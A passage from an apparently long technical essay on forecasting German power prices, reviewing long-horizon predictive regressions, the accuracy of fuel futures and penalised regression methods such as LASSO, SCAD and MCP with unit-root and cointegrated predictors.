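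Researchers then disagreed about how to run those simulations. In *Exchange rates and Fundamentals*, Kilian (1997) used a different simulation method and found that long-horizon tests were no better than short-horizon ones at detecting economically plausible effects. The apparent rise in predictability was therefore more likely to come from tests that reject too often. The published version, *Exchange Rates and Monetary Fundamentals* (Kilian, 1999), found some evidence that exchange rates were predictable, but none that they were more predictable at longer horizons.

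Berkowitz and Giorgianni (2001), in *Long-Horizon Exchange Rate Predictability?*, questioned the assumption that the exchange rate and its fundamentals are cointegrated, so that the gap between them is stationary. Simulations that make this assumption favour a finding of predictability. An earlier version of the paper reports that even two independent series could appear highly predictable at long horizons. Tests of whether the gap between power and fuel costs predicts next year's price face the same difficulty, since it is doubtful that a cointegrating relation lasts through a change in the power market.

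### Corrected tests

Researchers usually correct for overlapping errors with Newey–West standard errors, which perform poorly when the overlap is long. Hjalmarsson's *Inference in Long-Horizon Regressions* found that, in simulations with 500 observations and a horizon of 100, tests using them produced false findings about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

His own correction is to divide the ordinary t-statistic by √h. This works when the outcome is a sum of h unpredictable changes and the predictor's shocks are unrelated to them. To be significant at the 5% level, the ordinary t-statistic has to exceed about 10.7 at a horizon of 30 days and about 37 at 360 days. To use this test, a power-price forecaster would have to use the change in the power price over the next h days as the outcome, instead of its level.

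Fuel shocks affect the power price, so that simple version would not be enough. For such cases, Hjalmarsson adds the predictor's shocks over the next h periods to the regression, which removes their effect from the error. Calculating these shocks requires φ, and no sample is long enough to estimate it precisely. Hjalmarsson therefore repeats the test over a range of plausible values and keeps the least favourable result. In simulations, the false-positive rate stayed close to 5%, or below 5% when the horizon was a large share of the sample.

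Valkanov had instead divided the t-statistic by √T and simulated a new critical value for each case. This also controls false findings, but with either correction, a long-horizon test still has little chance of detecting a real effect. When the predictor matters, the regression error contains b times the predictor's future shocks, so a larger b increases the error as well as the effect. Hjalmarsson shows that once b is fairly large, the chance of detecting it depends on T/h and no longer on b. In simulations with 100 observations, tests at a horizon of 10 detected real effects less often than tests at a horizon of 1, and tests at a horizon of 20 did worse still. In some cases, tests based on uncorrected slopes detected a strong effect less often than a moderate one.

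Another approach reverses the regression, explaining the one-period change with the sum of the predictor's last h values, so that the errors no longer overlap. Hodrick's *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns* reports simulations in which this and two other alternatives performed better at long horizons than the standard errors then in use. But Boudoukh and colleagues (2020) found that the reversed regression gives a severely biased slope, so its coefficients are poorly suited to forecasting.

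The test in *Serial-Dependence and Persistence Robust Inference in Predictive Regressions* (Pitarakis, 2025) compares the squared residuals of a model with and without the predictor. It randomly divides the squared residuals of the model without the predictor into two groups and averages the two group means. When the groups have unequal expected sizes, this gives the test statistic a standard chi-square distribution whether or not the predictor has a near unit root. The test also allows for autocorrelated errors when the predictor is persistent, without a Newey–West adjustment. The theory assumes stationary squared errors, which is reasonable at a fixed, short horizon but doubtful when the horizon is a third of the window.

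The other test is designed for data with extreme values and long periods of high volatility, both of which the energy crisis produced. Ibragimov, Kim and Skrobotov (2025), in *Robust Cauchy-Based Methods for Predictive Regressions*, use an estimator that, without an intercept, is

slope = Σ sign(x) × y / Σ|x|

where sign(x) is 1 if the predictor is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. A crisis price of 300 EUR then has no more weight in the upper sum than a price of 30. One version of the test splits the sample into consecutive blocks and checks whether they agree. With a near unit root, it keeps false findings at the intended rate, but more data do not guarantee that it will detect a real effect. Both versions assume that the regression errors are unpredictable, so they suit forecasts one period ahead better than overlapping long-horizon ones.

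### Why the tests do not repair the forecast

All these tests check whether a coefficient is zero. A power-price forecaster already knows that gas affects the power price and needs to know how much weight to give today's gas price. In the four-year example, a corrected test would rightly show that a slope of −1 is not significant, but the forecast would still be 168 EUR. Hjalmarsson similarly notes that his own correction improves the test but offers little scope for improving the slope estimate, because φ is unknown.

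If the forecaster dropped fuel prices whenever the test failed to reject zero, they would probably drop them most of the time, even if b were 2, because there are only three separate spans of data. The forecast would usually be the plain average, which avoids coefficients with the wrong sign but gives up the large gain available if fuel follows a random walk.

Estimating at a short horizon is more promising. *New Methods for Inference in Long-Run Predictive Regressions*, an earlier version of Hjalmarsson's paper, reports that when the effect is real, short-horizon estimates converge on the true slope faster than long-horizon ones. In the running example, the one-day fuel coefficient has a standard error of about 0.02, so three years of data are plenty. If fuel prices follow a random walk, the same coefficient also applies a year ahead, so the forecaster does not need to estimate it again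 from three overlapping spans. If fuel prices return to a mean, the forecaster has to multiply the coefficient by φ^h, which depends only on how fuel prices behave.

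## Whether fuel prices themselves can be forecast

Even a forecaster who knows the exact coefficient on gas must also forecast the gas price for the delivery date. In the one-plant market, an error of 19 EUR in that price becomes an error of 38 EUR in the power price. The two simplest forecasts of the gas price are today's price, which is the no-change forecast, and today's price of a futures contract for the delivery month. If gas costs 100 EUR/MWh today and a contract for delivery in a year costs 60, the power price forecast is 228 EUR/MWh using today's gas price and 148 using the futures price.

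### What a futures price contains

A futures price is partly a forecast, but many people trade futures to reduce risk. A gas producer who worries about falling prices may accept less than the price they expect, and speculators buy the contract because they earn the difference on average. This difference is the risk premium:

Futures price = expected price − risk premium

If traders expect gas to cost 60 EUR and the premium is 3 EUR, the contract trades at 57. The premium is negative if buyers are keener to hedge than sellers.

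Storage also ties the futures price to the spot price, the price for immediate delivery. Reeve and Vigfusson (2011), in *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of Commodity Futures Prices*, write the relation as

Futures price = spot price × (1 + R + C − Y)

where R is the interest rate, C is the cost of storage and Y is the convenience yield, the benefit of having the fuel on hand. With gas at 30 EUR, interest of 3%, storage costs of 7% and no convenience yield, the year-ahead future should cost 33 EUR. If it cost more, a trader could borrow money, buy gas, store it and sell the future at a certain profit. When stocks are low, gas on hand is more valuable. A convenience yield of 30% would lower the future to 24 EUR.

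The gap between futures and spot prices is therefore usually small for goods that are cheap to store. From 1990 to 2010, the year-ahead futures price of nickel was within 5% of the spot price 73% of the time, compared with 29% for oil and 24% for natural gas.

Carbon allowances need no physical storage, and their owners can keep them for later years. So at 3% interest, the year-ahead future for an allowance that costs 70 EUR today should be about 72.10 EUR. The extra 2.10 EUR adds only 0.84 EUR to the example plant's running cost. Using the futures price instead of the no-change forecast should therefore make little difference for carbon, although either can be badly wrong.

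### How much a good future can help

The standard test regresses the change in the spot price on the gap between the future and the spot price:

Spot(t+h) − Spot(t) = α + β × [Future(t) − Spot(t)] + error

If α is 0 and β is 1, futures are right on average. If β is 0, the gap does not help predict the coming change. When α is 0, the futures forecast misses by (1 − β) × gap and the no-change forecast by β × gap, apart from an unpredictable error that both share. Futures therefore have the lower expected squared error whenever β is above one half.

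Futures can still have only a tiny advantage over a no-change forecast. Suppose that futures are right on average and the unpredictable part of a year's price change is typically 50%. If the futures price is 10% away from the spot price, the RMSE of the futures forecast is 0.98 times that of the no-change forecast. With a gap of 30%, the ratio is 0.86. An average over all dates includes many small gaps, so it may show almost no gain even if futures are the best forecast available.

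The table gives such averages for US markets. A ratio below 1 means that futures had the lower RMSE. (Reeve and Vigfusson report ratios of mean squared errors, so the table shows their square roots.)

| Study and period | Oil, 3 months | Oil, 12 months | Gas, 3 months | Gas, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reeve and Vigfusson, 1990–2010 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Reeve and Vigfusson, 2003–2010 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
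| Chinn and Coibion (2014), in *The Predictive Content of Commodity Futures*, 1990–2012 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Chinn and Coibion, 2003–2012 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.01 |

Most of the ratios are slightly below 1, and the gains shrink after 2003. At a ratio of 0.96, a typical year-ahead error of 38 EUR in the power price would fall by only about 1.5 EUR.

Gas futures predict price changes better at three months than at twelve, partly because gas prices are seasonal. In Chinn and Coibion's regressions, the gap between longer and shorter gas futures explained 24% of the variation in three-month price changes and 10% at twelve months. The three-month figure fell to 14% after they removed the seasonal pattern. That pattern helps little with year-ahead forecasts, which compare prices in roughly the same season.

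For oil, the evidence against futures is older and stronger. *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* (Alquist and Kilian, 2008) found that futures tended to be less accurate than a no-change forecast because the futures price moves around the spot price. Alquist and Kilian trace these movements to the convenience yield, which can change for reasons that have little to do with next year's price. In the published version (Alquist and Kilian, 2010), which covers January 1991 to February 2007, the no-change forecast tended to beat other econometric models at every horizon from one to twelve months, and it was much more accurate than surveys of professional forecasters. Chinn and Coibion report that *Forecasting the Price of Oil* (Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson, 2011) also found little evidence that oil futures systematically beat the no-change forecast, though other methods rarely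 did better.

Statistical models of past prices do not forecast fuel prices well. Chinn and Coibion also forecast each commodity's price from its own history with ARIMA models, which use past values and past shocks. From 2003 to 2012, the models' year-ahead RMSE was 28% higher for oil and 19% higher for gas than that of a no-change forecast.

In June 2008, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke questioned whether policymakers should continue to base commodity price forecasts on futures, given their poor record. Reeve and Vigfusson attribute part of that record to the years 2003 to 2005, when traders mistook a lasting rise in oil prices for a temporary one. Futures stayed below the spot price, and the no-change forecast was more accurate.

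To remove the risk premium, Reeve and Vigfusson re-estimated α and β each month from the previous 30 months and used them to adjust the futures price. For year-ahead forecasts over their full sample, unadjusted futures had an RMSE about 9% lower than adjusted ones for gas and 21% lower for oil. Thirty months contain only two and a half separate one-year periods, so the estimates were bound to be unstable. Baumeister and Kilian (2016) had more success with oil, reporting a measure of price expectations substantially more accurate than the alternatives.

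### When futures and spot prices are far apart

If futures prices have forecasting value that is hard to detect when they are close to spot prices, it should be easier to detect when the gap is large. Reeve and Vigfusson therefore grouped their forecasts by the ratio of the futures price to the spot price. Haag, Hottman and Tinkham (2026) repeated the exercise in *Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices*, using monthly data from 2005 and year-ahead forecasts made up to July 2025. The table shows the year-ahead RMSE of futures relative to that of a no-change forecast, again using the square roots of the older study's figures. The newer oil figures are for WTI, the US benchmark.

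| Future ÷ spot price | Oil, Reeve and Vigfusson | Oil, Haag and colleagues | Gas, Reeve and Vigfusson | Gas, Haag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 1.16 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 1.05 to 1.15 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Above 1.15 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 1.16 |

Oil futures were clearly useful for forecasting the spot price when they were far from it. Gas futures were useful when they were far below the spot price. When they were above it, a no-change forecast did better in the newer data.

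The newer study's regression helps explain this asymmetry. For year-ahead gas, Haag and colleagues estimate α at −8% and β at 0.86. If the futures price is 20% below the spot price, the regression predicts a fall of 25%, so the futures forecast is about 5 points too high and the no-change forecast 25. If the futures price is 20% above the spot price, the regression predicts a rise of only 9%, so the futures forecast is 11 points too high and the no-change forecast 9 points too low.

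The negative α is probably due largely to US shale production, which pushed gas prices down for much of the period. When prices fall and traders did not foresee it, low forecasts look better than high ones. Europe had no shale boom, so the asymmetry may not apply to the Dutch TTF gas price that matters for German power.

The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of monthly observations. Year-ahead forecasts overlap, so twenty years contain only about twenty separate outcomes. The table divides these into groups, and a single price spike could dominate one group. The IMF study *Do Commodity Futures Help Forecast Spot Prices?* tested ten commodities at horizons of up to two years and found that the accuracy of futures did not depend on the slope of the futures curve. It still found futures hard to beat out of sample.

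After the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026, oil futures for later delivery stayed far below the spot price, and some observers thought traders were too optimistic. The crisis will be a useful test of whether futures can predict oil prices, but the year-ahead forecasts in the newer study end before it began.

### Slow return to a moving level

Futures could be especially useful if fuel prices return to a mean but three years of data are too short to measure how fast. Suppose gas costs 100 EUR, and traders expect it to return towards 30 EUR with a half-life of 180 days. Ignoring the risk premium, the contract for delivery in 360 days should cost 47.50 EUR. A forecaster could read the expected fall from the futures curve without estimating φ.

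But the level to which prices return may itself move. Pindyck (1999), in *The long-run evolution of energy prices*, used up to 127 years of data to study whether such a model could forecast oil, coal and gas prices over 20 years or more. In simplified form, the model is

Price(t) = c × Price(t−1) + level(t) + slope(t) × t + error(t)

where t is the year and the price is the logarithm of the price after inflation. If c is below 1, the price is drawn towards a trend line, but the level and slope of that line also change unpredictably. The economic argument is that prices should follow the long-run cost of production, which depends on demand, extraction costs and remaining reserves.

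Bernard, Dufour and colleagues (2011), in *An Identification-Robust Test for Time-Varying Parameters in the Dynamics of Energy Prices*, describe Pindyck's forecasting results as mixed but promising. They retested his model on the same US data, which end in 1996. A random walk gave the best oil price forecasts at short and long horizons. Pindyck's model was preferable for gas one year ahead and for coal in the long run, although their diagnostic tests suggested it was too restrictive to fit the data fully.

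The gas result covers the horizon a power forecaster needs, but it comes from annual US prices, many of them from before deregulation. Even if prices return to a trend over many years, one year is much shorter than the half-life of a deviation from that trend, and at that horizon a no-change forecast is more accurate than a forecast of the long-run mean.

Haag and colleagues tried a simpler kind of reversion that needs no long-run level. Their benchmark for year-ahead gas prices assumes that 29% of the past year's log change will reverse. If gas has risen from 30 to 100 EUR, the forecast is about 71 EUR. When futures were more than 15% below the spot price, the RMSE of futures-based forecasts was 30% lower than that of a no-change forecast, but only 12% lower than that of this benchmark. Much of what futures predicted after a price spike was therefore a partial reversal that a simple rule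 could also predict. However, the rule had an unfair advantage because the 29% was estimated from the full sample, including the years being forecast.

### Futures in the German power forecasts

Ghelasi and Ziel tested whether a richer set of futures directly improves power-price forecasts. Their lagged regression originally used front-month futures for gas, coal, oil and carbon. They replaced these with contracts for the month being forecast and the months just before and after it where available. At shorter horizons, they also added older quotes for the same months.

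In forecasts four months ahead, the three-month contract often received more weight than the four-month contract, even though the latter covers the delivery month. In 2015–2019, the average gas coefficient was 0.32 on the three-month contract and 0.06 on the four-month one. Ghelasi and Ziel suggest that the nearer contract's price contains more information because people trade it more, and they take this as some evidence for using front-month futures at every horizon.

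Chinn and Coibion's results give this explanation limited support. Futures prices were less biased in markets with more trading, but differences in trading accounted for only about 10% of the variation between markets. Neighbouring contracts also have very similar prices, so weight can shift between them with little effect on a regression's fit. The split between the three-month and four-month contracts is therefore weak evidence about which one predicts better.

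At 360 days the coefficients look implausible. Gas futures received no weight in either half of the data. In 2020–2024, all the fuel weight went to two carbon contracts, whose average coefficients add up to about 2.2 tonnes of CO2 per MWh of electricity. Even an old lignite plant emits 1.33 tonnes per MWh in Ghelasi and Ziel's figures. Carbon prices were probably a stand-in for the general rise in energy prices.

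The table compares the RMSE of the two versions, in EUR/MWh, for April 2018 to April 2024.

| Days ahead | Front-month futures only | Wider set of futures | Weekday average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 56.00 | 63.20 | 77.79 |
| 90 | 70.16 | 84.13 | 78.78 |
| 180 | 102.57 | 104.06 | 79.68 |
| 270 | 141.83 | 133.84 | 80.11 |
| 360 | 178.46 | 173.51 | 80.17 |

The wider set made forecasts worse up to 180 days ahead and slightly better from 210 days, but at those longer horizons both versions were much less accurate than the weekday average. At 360 days, the wider set had a lower RMSE than front-month futures alone because it avoided some very large errors. Its average absolute error was higher, at 137.72 EUR compared with 130.45 EUR.

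These results reflect both how well futures predict fuel prices and how hard it is to estimate a lagged regression. A forecaster can separate the two by regressing power prices on same-day fuel prices and then inserting futures prices into the fitted equation. This removes the estimation problem, but any error in the futures still carries over into the power price forecast.

Such an error can be large, as in late 2021, when year-ahead gas and coal futures were cheaper than front-month ones, implying that prices would fall. Prices instead rose sharply over the next year and fell only in early 2023. Suppose the front-month gas future costs 100 EUR/MWh, the year-ahead future costs 70, and gas turns out to cost 130 a year later. In the one-plant market, the no-change forecast of the power price would be 60 EUR/MWh too low and the futures forecast 120 EUR/MWh too low.

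## Penalised regression with unit-root predictors, 2018 to 2026

Gas, coal, oil and carbon prices often rise and fall together, so a regression can shift weight from one to another with little effect on its fit. Penalised regression adds a penalty for large coefficients, so a predictor keeps its weight only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Ghelasi and Ziel use one version, the elastic net, in their German power-price model. Forecasters hoped the penalty would automatically discard a fuel price at horizons where it had stopped helping. But statisticians had developed the theory for data without unit roots, and much of it fails when unit roots are present.

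### Three penalties

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the average squared error. Penalised regression minimises

Average squared error + λ × [α × Σ|b| + (1 − α) × Σb²]

where the sums run over all the coefficients b except the intercept. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1 this is LASSO, with α = 0 it is ridge regression, and anything in between is an elastic net.

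For a single predictor with a variance of 1, LASSO moves the least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and stops if it gets there. Ridge divides the coefficient by 1 + λ. The table uses λ = 1.

| Least squares | LASSO | Ridge | Elastic net, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Unlike ridge, LASSO and the elastic net can set a coefficient to exactly zero. If every coefficient is zero, only the intercept remains and the forecast is the average. Forecasters usually choose the penalty strength, λ, by cross-validation. They fit the model to part of the data with many values of λ and keep the value that gives the smallest errors on the rest. In principle, a penalised regression should fall back to the average when fuel prices don't improve the forecast.

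### Wandering predictors and the size of the penalty

A penalty on coefficients depends on the units of the predictors. In a three-year window, a random walk with daily shocks of 1 EUR is typically 13.5 EUR from its average. With a coefficient of 1, a swing of that size moves the forecast by 13.5 EUR, and the LASSO penalty is λ. A stationary predictor with a standard deviation of 1 needs a coefficient of 13.5 to have the same typical effect, which raises the penalty to 13.5λ. Mei and Shi (2022) point out in *On LASSO for High Dimensional Predictive Regression* that plain LASSO therefore tends to select unit-root predictors more often.

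Most software avoids this by standardising, which multiplies each coefficient's penalty by the predictor's standard deviation, so both predictors in the example have a penalty of 13.5λ. But a random walk has no fixed standard deviation. In a window four times as long, its typical standard deviation doubles to 27 EUR. This doubles the penalty on the same fuel coefficient, while the penalty for the stationary predictor stays the same. The penalty on a given gas coefficient is also larger in a three-year window that includes an energy crisis than in a calm one.

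A penalty that depends on the size of a predictor's swings does little harm when a random-walk predictor matters on its own, because larger swings also make the predictor's effect easier to detect. It causes trouble when the useful information is the gap between two wandering prices, because the gap is stationary and small compared with the swings in each price.

### Breaking up cointegrated groups

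*On LASSO for Predictive Regression* (Lee, Shi and Gao, 2018) studies regressions that mix stationary predictors, separate random walks and cointegrated groups, with a fixed number of predictors and a growing sample. Plain LASSO cannot handle all three types with one λ, because a penalty strong enough to remove useless random walks distorts the coefficients of the other predictors. Standardised LASSO penalises cointegrated predictors too heavily.

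The adaptive LASSO does better. It first runs least squares, then divides each coefficient's penalty by the size of its first estimate, so predictors with small estimates face large penalties. As the sample size T grows, the first estimate for a useless random walk shrinks in proportion to 1/T. For a useless cointegrated pair, the two estimates shrink only in proportion to 1/√T, because the prices move so closely together that their effects are hard to separate. The penalty is then too weak to remove both reliably, but in large samples it removes at least one. If one remains, it is a random walk without its partner, and a second round of the adaptive LASSO removes it. Lee and colleagues call this two-round procedure the twin adaptive LASSO.

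The methods were tested in simulations with eight predictors, including one useless cointegrated pair. The last column gives the mean squared forecast error with 200 observations.

| Method | Removes both of the pair, 200 observations | Removes both, 800 observations | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LASSO | 1% | 9% | 1.072 |
| Standardised LASSO | 2% | 22% | 1.075 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 27% | 66% | 1.063 |
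| Twin adaptive LASSO | 52% | 99% | 1.060 |

Least squares had an error of 1.082 with all eight predictors and 1.045 with only the relevant ones. The methods keep very different predictors but forecast one period ahead almost equally well.

Lee and colleagues also forecast US stock returns with 12 predictors, using monthly data from 1945 to 2012, in a rare test of LASSO at long horizons. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points for ten-year estimation windows.

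| Horizon | Historical average | Least squares | Standardised LASSO | Twin adaptive LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.34 | 4.57 | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| 1 year | 20.72 | 18.45 | 17.22 | 17.47 |
| 3 years | 52.54 | 44.80 | 42.14 | 36.10 |

A three-year horizon is 30% of the window, a similar share to a 360-day horizon with three years of power prices. Yet every regression beat the average, the opposite of the German result. I would not rely heavily on this finding, because the sample contains fewer than twenty separate three-year outcomes.

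With 15-year windows and a one-year horizon, the twin adaptive LASSO (20.57) did much worse than plain LASSO (17.17), because it missed the recovery after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Cointegrated or spurious?

In those simulations the useless predictors were few. Smeekes and Wijler (2018), in *Macroeconomic forecasting using penalized regression methods*, tested what happens when there are many. They generated a series y from an error-correction model with three random walks:

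Change in y(t) = −g × [y(t−1) − b₁x₁(t−1) − b₂x₂(t−1) − b₃x₃(t−1)] + error(t)

They then added useless predictors to bring the total to 10, 50 or 100. In one version these were all stationary, and in the other about half were unrelated random walks. Each of the 1,000 samples had 100 observations. The table shows results for 50 predictors and g = 1, meaning the whole gap closes in one period. The last row gives the mean squared forecast error relative to least squares with only the three relevant predictors.

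| | LASSO, stationary extras | LASSO, half random walks | Adaptive LASSO, stationary extras | Adaptive LASSO, half random walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all three relevant predictors | 93% | 83% | 99.6% | 79% |
| Keeps exactly those three | 20% | 0.2% | 62% | 4% |
| Average number kept | 6.3 | 10.0 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Relative forecast error | 1.51 | 1.58 | 1.09 | 1.34 |

When the candidates included unrelated random walks, neither method reliably separated the cointegrated predictors from the spurious ones. The elastic net did almost exactly as well as LASSO. The forecasts were still better than those from least squares with all 50 predictors, which had a relative error of 2.20, because dropping even some of the useless predictors reduces the noise.

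Power prices probably adjust to fuel costs more slowly than in the easy case where the gap closes in one period. With g = 0.1 and half the extra predictors random walks, the adaptive LASSO kept all three relevant predictors in only 13% of samples, and kept 12.7 predictors on average. But its relative forecast error was 0.38, far better than least squares with the right predictors. When the gap closes slowly, the least-squares residuals drift, and a few unrelated random walks can track this drift well enough to forecast the next period. The advantage was gone by ten steps ahead, and the forecasts kept getting worse at longer horizons. Accurate short-horizon forecasts are therefore no evidence that a penalty has picked the right fuels for forecasting a year ahead.

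In this case, the relative error fell further, to 0.14, when Smeekes and Wijler differenced each series for which a Dickey–Fuller test did not reject a unit root, although the adaptive LASSO then kept almost no predictors. With g = 1, levels did better than differenced data, with an error of 1.25 compared with 1.73.

In a later review, *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration*, Smeekes and Wijler (2019) advise against estimating everything in levels when there are many predictors. A method that searches through dozens of random walks is likely to find one that happens to resemble the target. Including past values of the variables gives some protection in a small regression, but with many predictors there are too many past values to include, and the penalty may remove those that are included. A power-price forecaster with four fuels has less of this problem,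 and can exempt recent power prices from the penalty.

Another option is to penalise an error-correction model directly. Smeekes and Wijler (2020) do this in *An automated approach towards sparse single-equation cointegration modelling* with SPECS, a method that does not require testing for unit roots or cointegration first.

### When LASSO works with many random walks

Mei and Shi proved that LASSO can be consistent, meaning that its coefficients converge on their true values, even with more random-walk predictors than observations. Their argument starts from a bound on the sum of the absolute errors in the coefficients:

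Total coefficient error ≤ 4 × λ × s / κ

Here s is the number of relevant predictors, and κ measures how easily small groups of predictors can be distinguished in the data. The bound holds if λ is large enough to outweigh chance correlations between the predictors and the regression error.

Among many random walks, some will look alike by chance, as Yule's did, and this lowers κ. But the swings of a random walk also grow with the sample size, which raises κ. Mei and Shi showed that the second effect is larger, with κ at least of order T/(s × log p) for p predictors. Substituting this into the bound gives a total error of order s²/T, apart from powers of log p, compared with s/√T for ordinary data. LASSO therefore keeps the fast convergence that least squares has under cointegration.

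The main conditions are:

- The regression error is stationary, so the predictors account for any unit root in the target.
- Extreme shocks are very rare, and autocorrelation in the shocks fades quickly.
- The shocks to different predictors are not too strongly correlated.
- The number of predictors grows no faster than some power of T, and the number of relevant ones grows more slowly than the fourth root of T.

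The first condition excludes spurious regression by assumption. Fuel prices in an energy crisis fit the second and third conditions poorly because they make extreme moves at the same time.

Mei and Shi also reported that the guarantee for standardised LASSO still holds when some predictors are stationary or cointegrated. Four years later, in a paper with other co-authors, they reached a less favourable conclusion about cointegrated predictors.

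### Why LASSO drops a useful gap

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Cointegrated Regressors*, explain the problem with two predictors. Price B is a random walk, price A equals B plus a stationary gap, and the target depends on yesterday's gap:

y(t) = c × [A(t−1) − B(t−1)] + error(t)

The right coefficients are c on A and −c on B. Suppose c = 1, the gap and the error each have a variance of 1, and both prices have a standard deviation of 13.5 in the estimation window. With λ = 0.1, keeping both coefficients leaves an average squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1 × (13.5 + 13.5) = 2.7, for a total of 3.7. Dropping both leaves an average squared error of 2 and adds no penalty, for a total of 2. Standardised LASSO gives A a coefficient of about 0.002 and B a coefficient of zero. If the forecaster had supplied the gap itself as a predictor, LASSO would have given it a coefficient of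 0.95.

This gets worse as the sample grows, because the standard deviations grow with √T and λ has to shrink more slowly than 1/√T to keep out chance correlations. The penalty for the right coefficients therefore grows without limit, while the loss from dropping them stays at 2. Chen and colleagues note that similar arguments apply to ridge regression and the elastic net.

Their remedy is a penalty that stops growing once a coefficient is clearly different from zero. With t as the coefficient times the predictor's standard deviation, the two best-known versions are:

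- **SCAD:** λ|t| up to |t| = λ, then (2aλ|t| − t² − λ²) / (2(a − 1)) up to |t| = aλ, and a constant (a + 1)λ²/2 beyond that.
- **MCP:** λ|t| − t²/(2a) up to |t| = aλ, and a constant aλ²/2 beyond that.

Chen and colleagues set a to the usual values of 3.7 for SCAD and 3 for MCP. These values reverse the result of the comparison in the example.

| Penalty | Total cost of the right coefficients | Total cost of dropping both |
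|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 3.70 | 2.00 |
| SCAD | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| MCP | 1.03 | 2.00 |

With a flat penalty, the software may stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, and a model with many coefficients may overfit because each one adds so little to the penalty. Chen and colleagues therefore also cap the total penalty. They prove that, if the relevant coefficients are not too small, the best solution under the cap matches the least-squares fit using only the relevant predictors, with probability approaching one as the sample grows.

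A simulation with 300 observations and 300 predictors, six of them relevant, covered a wide range of values for λ. LASSO's lowest average squared forecast error across those values was more than 1.7 times that of least squares with the six relevant predictors, so poor tuning does not explain the difference. For SCAD and MCP, the ratio was close to 1.

### Euro-area unemployment

Chen and colleagues then forecast the euro-area unemployment rate one to three months ahead with data from January 2000 to September 2025. The predictors were last month's rate and 37 other series in four groups, and tests showed cointegration in three of the groups. On average, LASSO selected 2.2 of the 37 series, nearly all of them confidence surveys, while SCAD selected 7.9 and MCP 7.6. The table shows the RMSE in percentage points for 2010 to 2025, with ten-year windows.

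| Months ahead | LASSO | SCAD with cap | MCP with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.178 | 0.139 | 0.140 |
| 3 | 0.249 | 0.215 | 0.218 |

The gains over LASSO were between 13% and 22%. They were smaller in some other settings, such as 3% to 5% for three-month forecasts from 2020 with the same window length. LASSO often did worse than the best of three simple benchmarks, including the no-change forecast.

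Some of the advantage of SCAD and MCP over LASSO may come from one predictor, last month's unemployment rate, rather than from cointegration. The unemployment rate is itself close to a random walk, so the coefficient on last month's rate should be near 1. LASSO shrinks that coefficient along with the rest, while SCAD and MCP barely shrink it.

### Gas, coal, oil and carbon prices

The proof that LASSO is inconsistent covers coefficients of opposite sign whose effects on the shared trend nearly cancel. A power-price forecaster creates this pattern by using the change in the power price as the target and leaving the predictors in levels. The error-correction term from the one-plant market is then

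−0.05 × [Power − 2 × Gas − 0.4 × CO2]

and LASSO is likely to drop it, because the penalty treats each price as a separate random walk. If the target is the level of the power price and gas is the only fuel, the coefficients are 0.95 on today's power price and 0.1 on gas. Both are positive, and their total penalty is about the same as for a coefficient of 1 on the power price alone, so the fit decides between them.

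Fuel prices that move together cause a different problem, because several sets of coefficients can fit the past equally well. Suppose the true power price is 2 × Gas + 28 and coal has always cost half as much as gas. The table gives the standardised penalties for three such sets, assuming the gas price has a standard deviation of 13.5 EUR.

| Coefficients | LASSO penalty | Ridge penalty | Change in forecast if gas alone rises by 20 EUR |
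|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on gas | 27λ | 729λ | 40 EUR |
| 1 on gas, 2 on coal | 27λ | 365λ | 20 EUR |
| 4 on coal | 27λ | 729λ | 0 EUR |

LASSO does not distinguish between the three. Ridge and the elastic net select the even split, which is wrong by 20 EUR as soon as gas and coal prices diverge. SCAD and MCP select a single fuel but cannot identify the right one. Real fuel prices are not exactly proportional, so the data contain some information about the right split, but it accumulates slowly. Even least squares with the right predictors estimates the coefficients of a cointegrated group at the 1/√T rate. Carbon contracts could therefore easily receive the weight that belongs to gas, as they seem to have done in the German year-ahead forecasts.

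### When the horizon is a year

The theorems require a stationary error but not a stationary target. Mei and Shi prove them for forecasts one period ahead, as do Chen and colleagues. Lee and colleagues allow autocorrelated errors, so their results cover overlapping forecasts at a short, fixed horizon. The longest horizon in the unemployment study was three months, with at least 120 months of data. The same proportion of a three-year window is 27 days.

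At 360 days, the error in a lagged regression contains 360 fuel shocks, and none of these results applies. Choosing λ also becomes unreliable. Smeekes and Wijler describe a form of cross-validation that tests on the last third of the sample, which in a three-year window is 365 days, or about one separate outcome at this horizon. Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use ten blocks, which in the same window would be about 110 days each. Errors 110 days apart have a correlation of about 0.69, so a coefficient that fits one block by chance will probably fit its neighbours too, and cross-validation will tend to choose too weak a penalty.

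In the four-year example of a gas crisis, last year's gas price had a slope of −1, and even a well-chosen penalty cannot correct the forecast. Halving the slope lowers the power-price forecast only from 168 to 155 EUR/MWh, and removing it returns the forecast to the average, which was also far too high. LASSO, ridge and the elastic net can shrink that slope towards zero but cannot make it positive. A positive slope requires information from outside the sample, such as an engineer's limits on the coefficient.

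## Fuel prices in German power forecasts from one day to one year ahead

The theory of penalised regression does not cover forecasts made a year ahead from three years of data. Ghelasi and Ziel tested such forecasts in the German day-ahead market. One day ahead, their lagged regressions with fuel prices were far more accurate than simple benchmarks. At 90 days the two were about equally accurate, and at 180 days the regressions were clearly worse. Fuel prices were only partly responsible, because in the worst year the year-ahead errors were even larger without them.

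### The energy crisis and the design of the test

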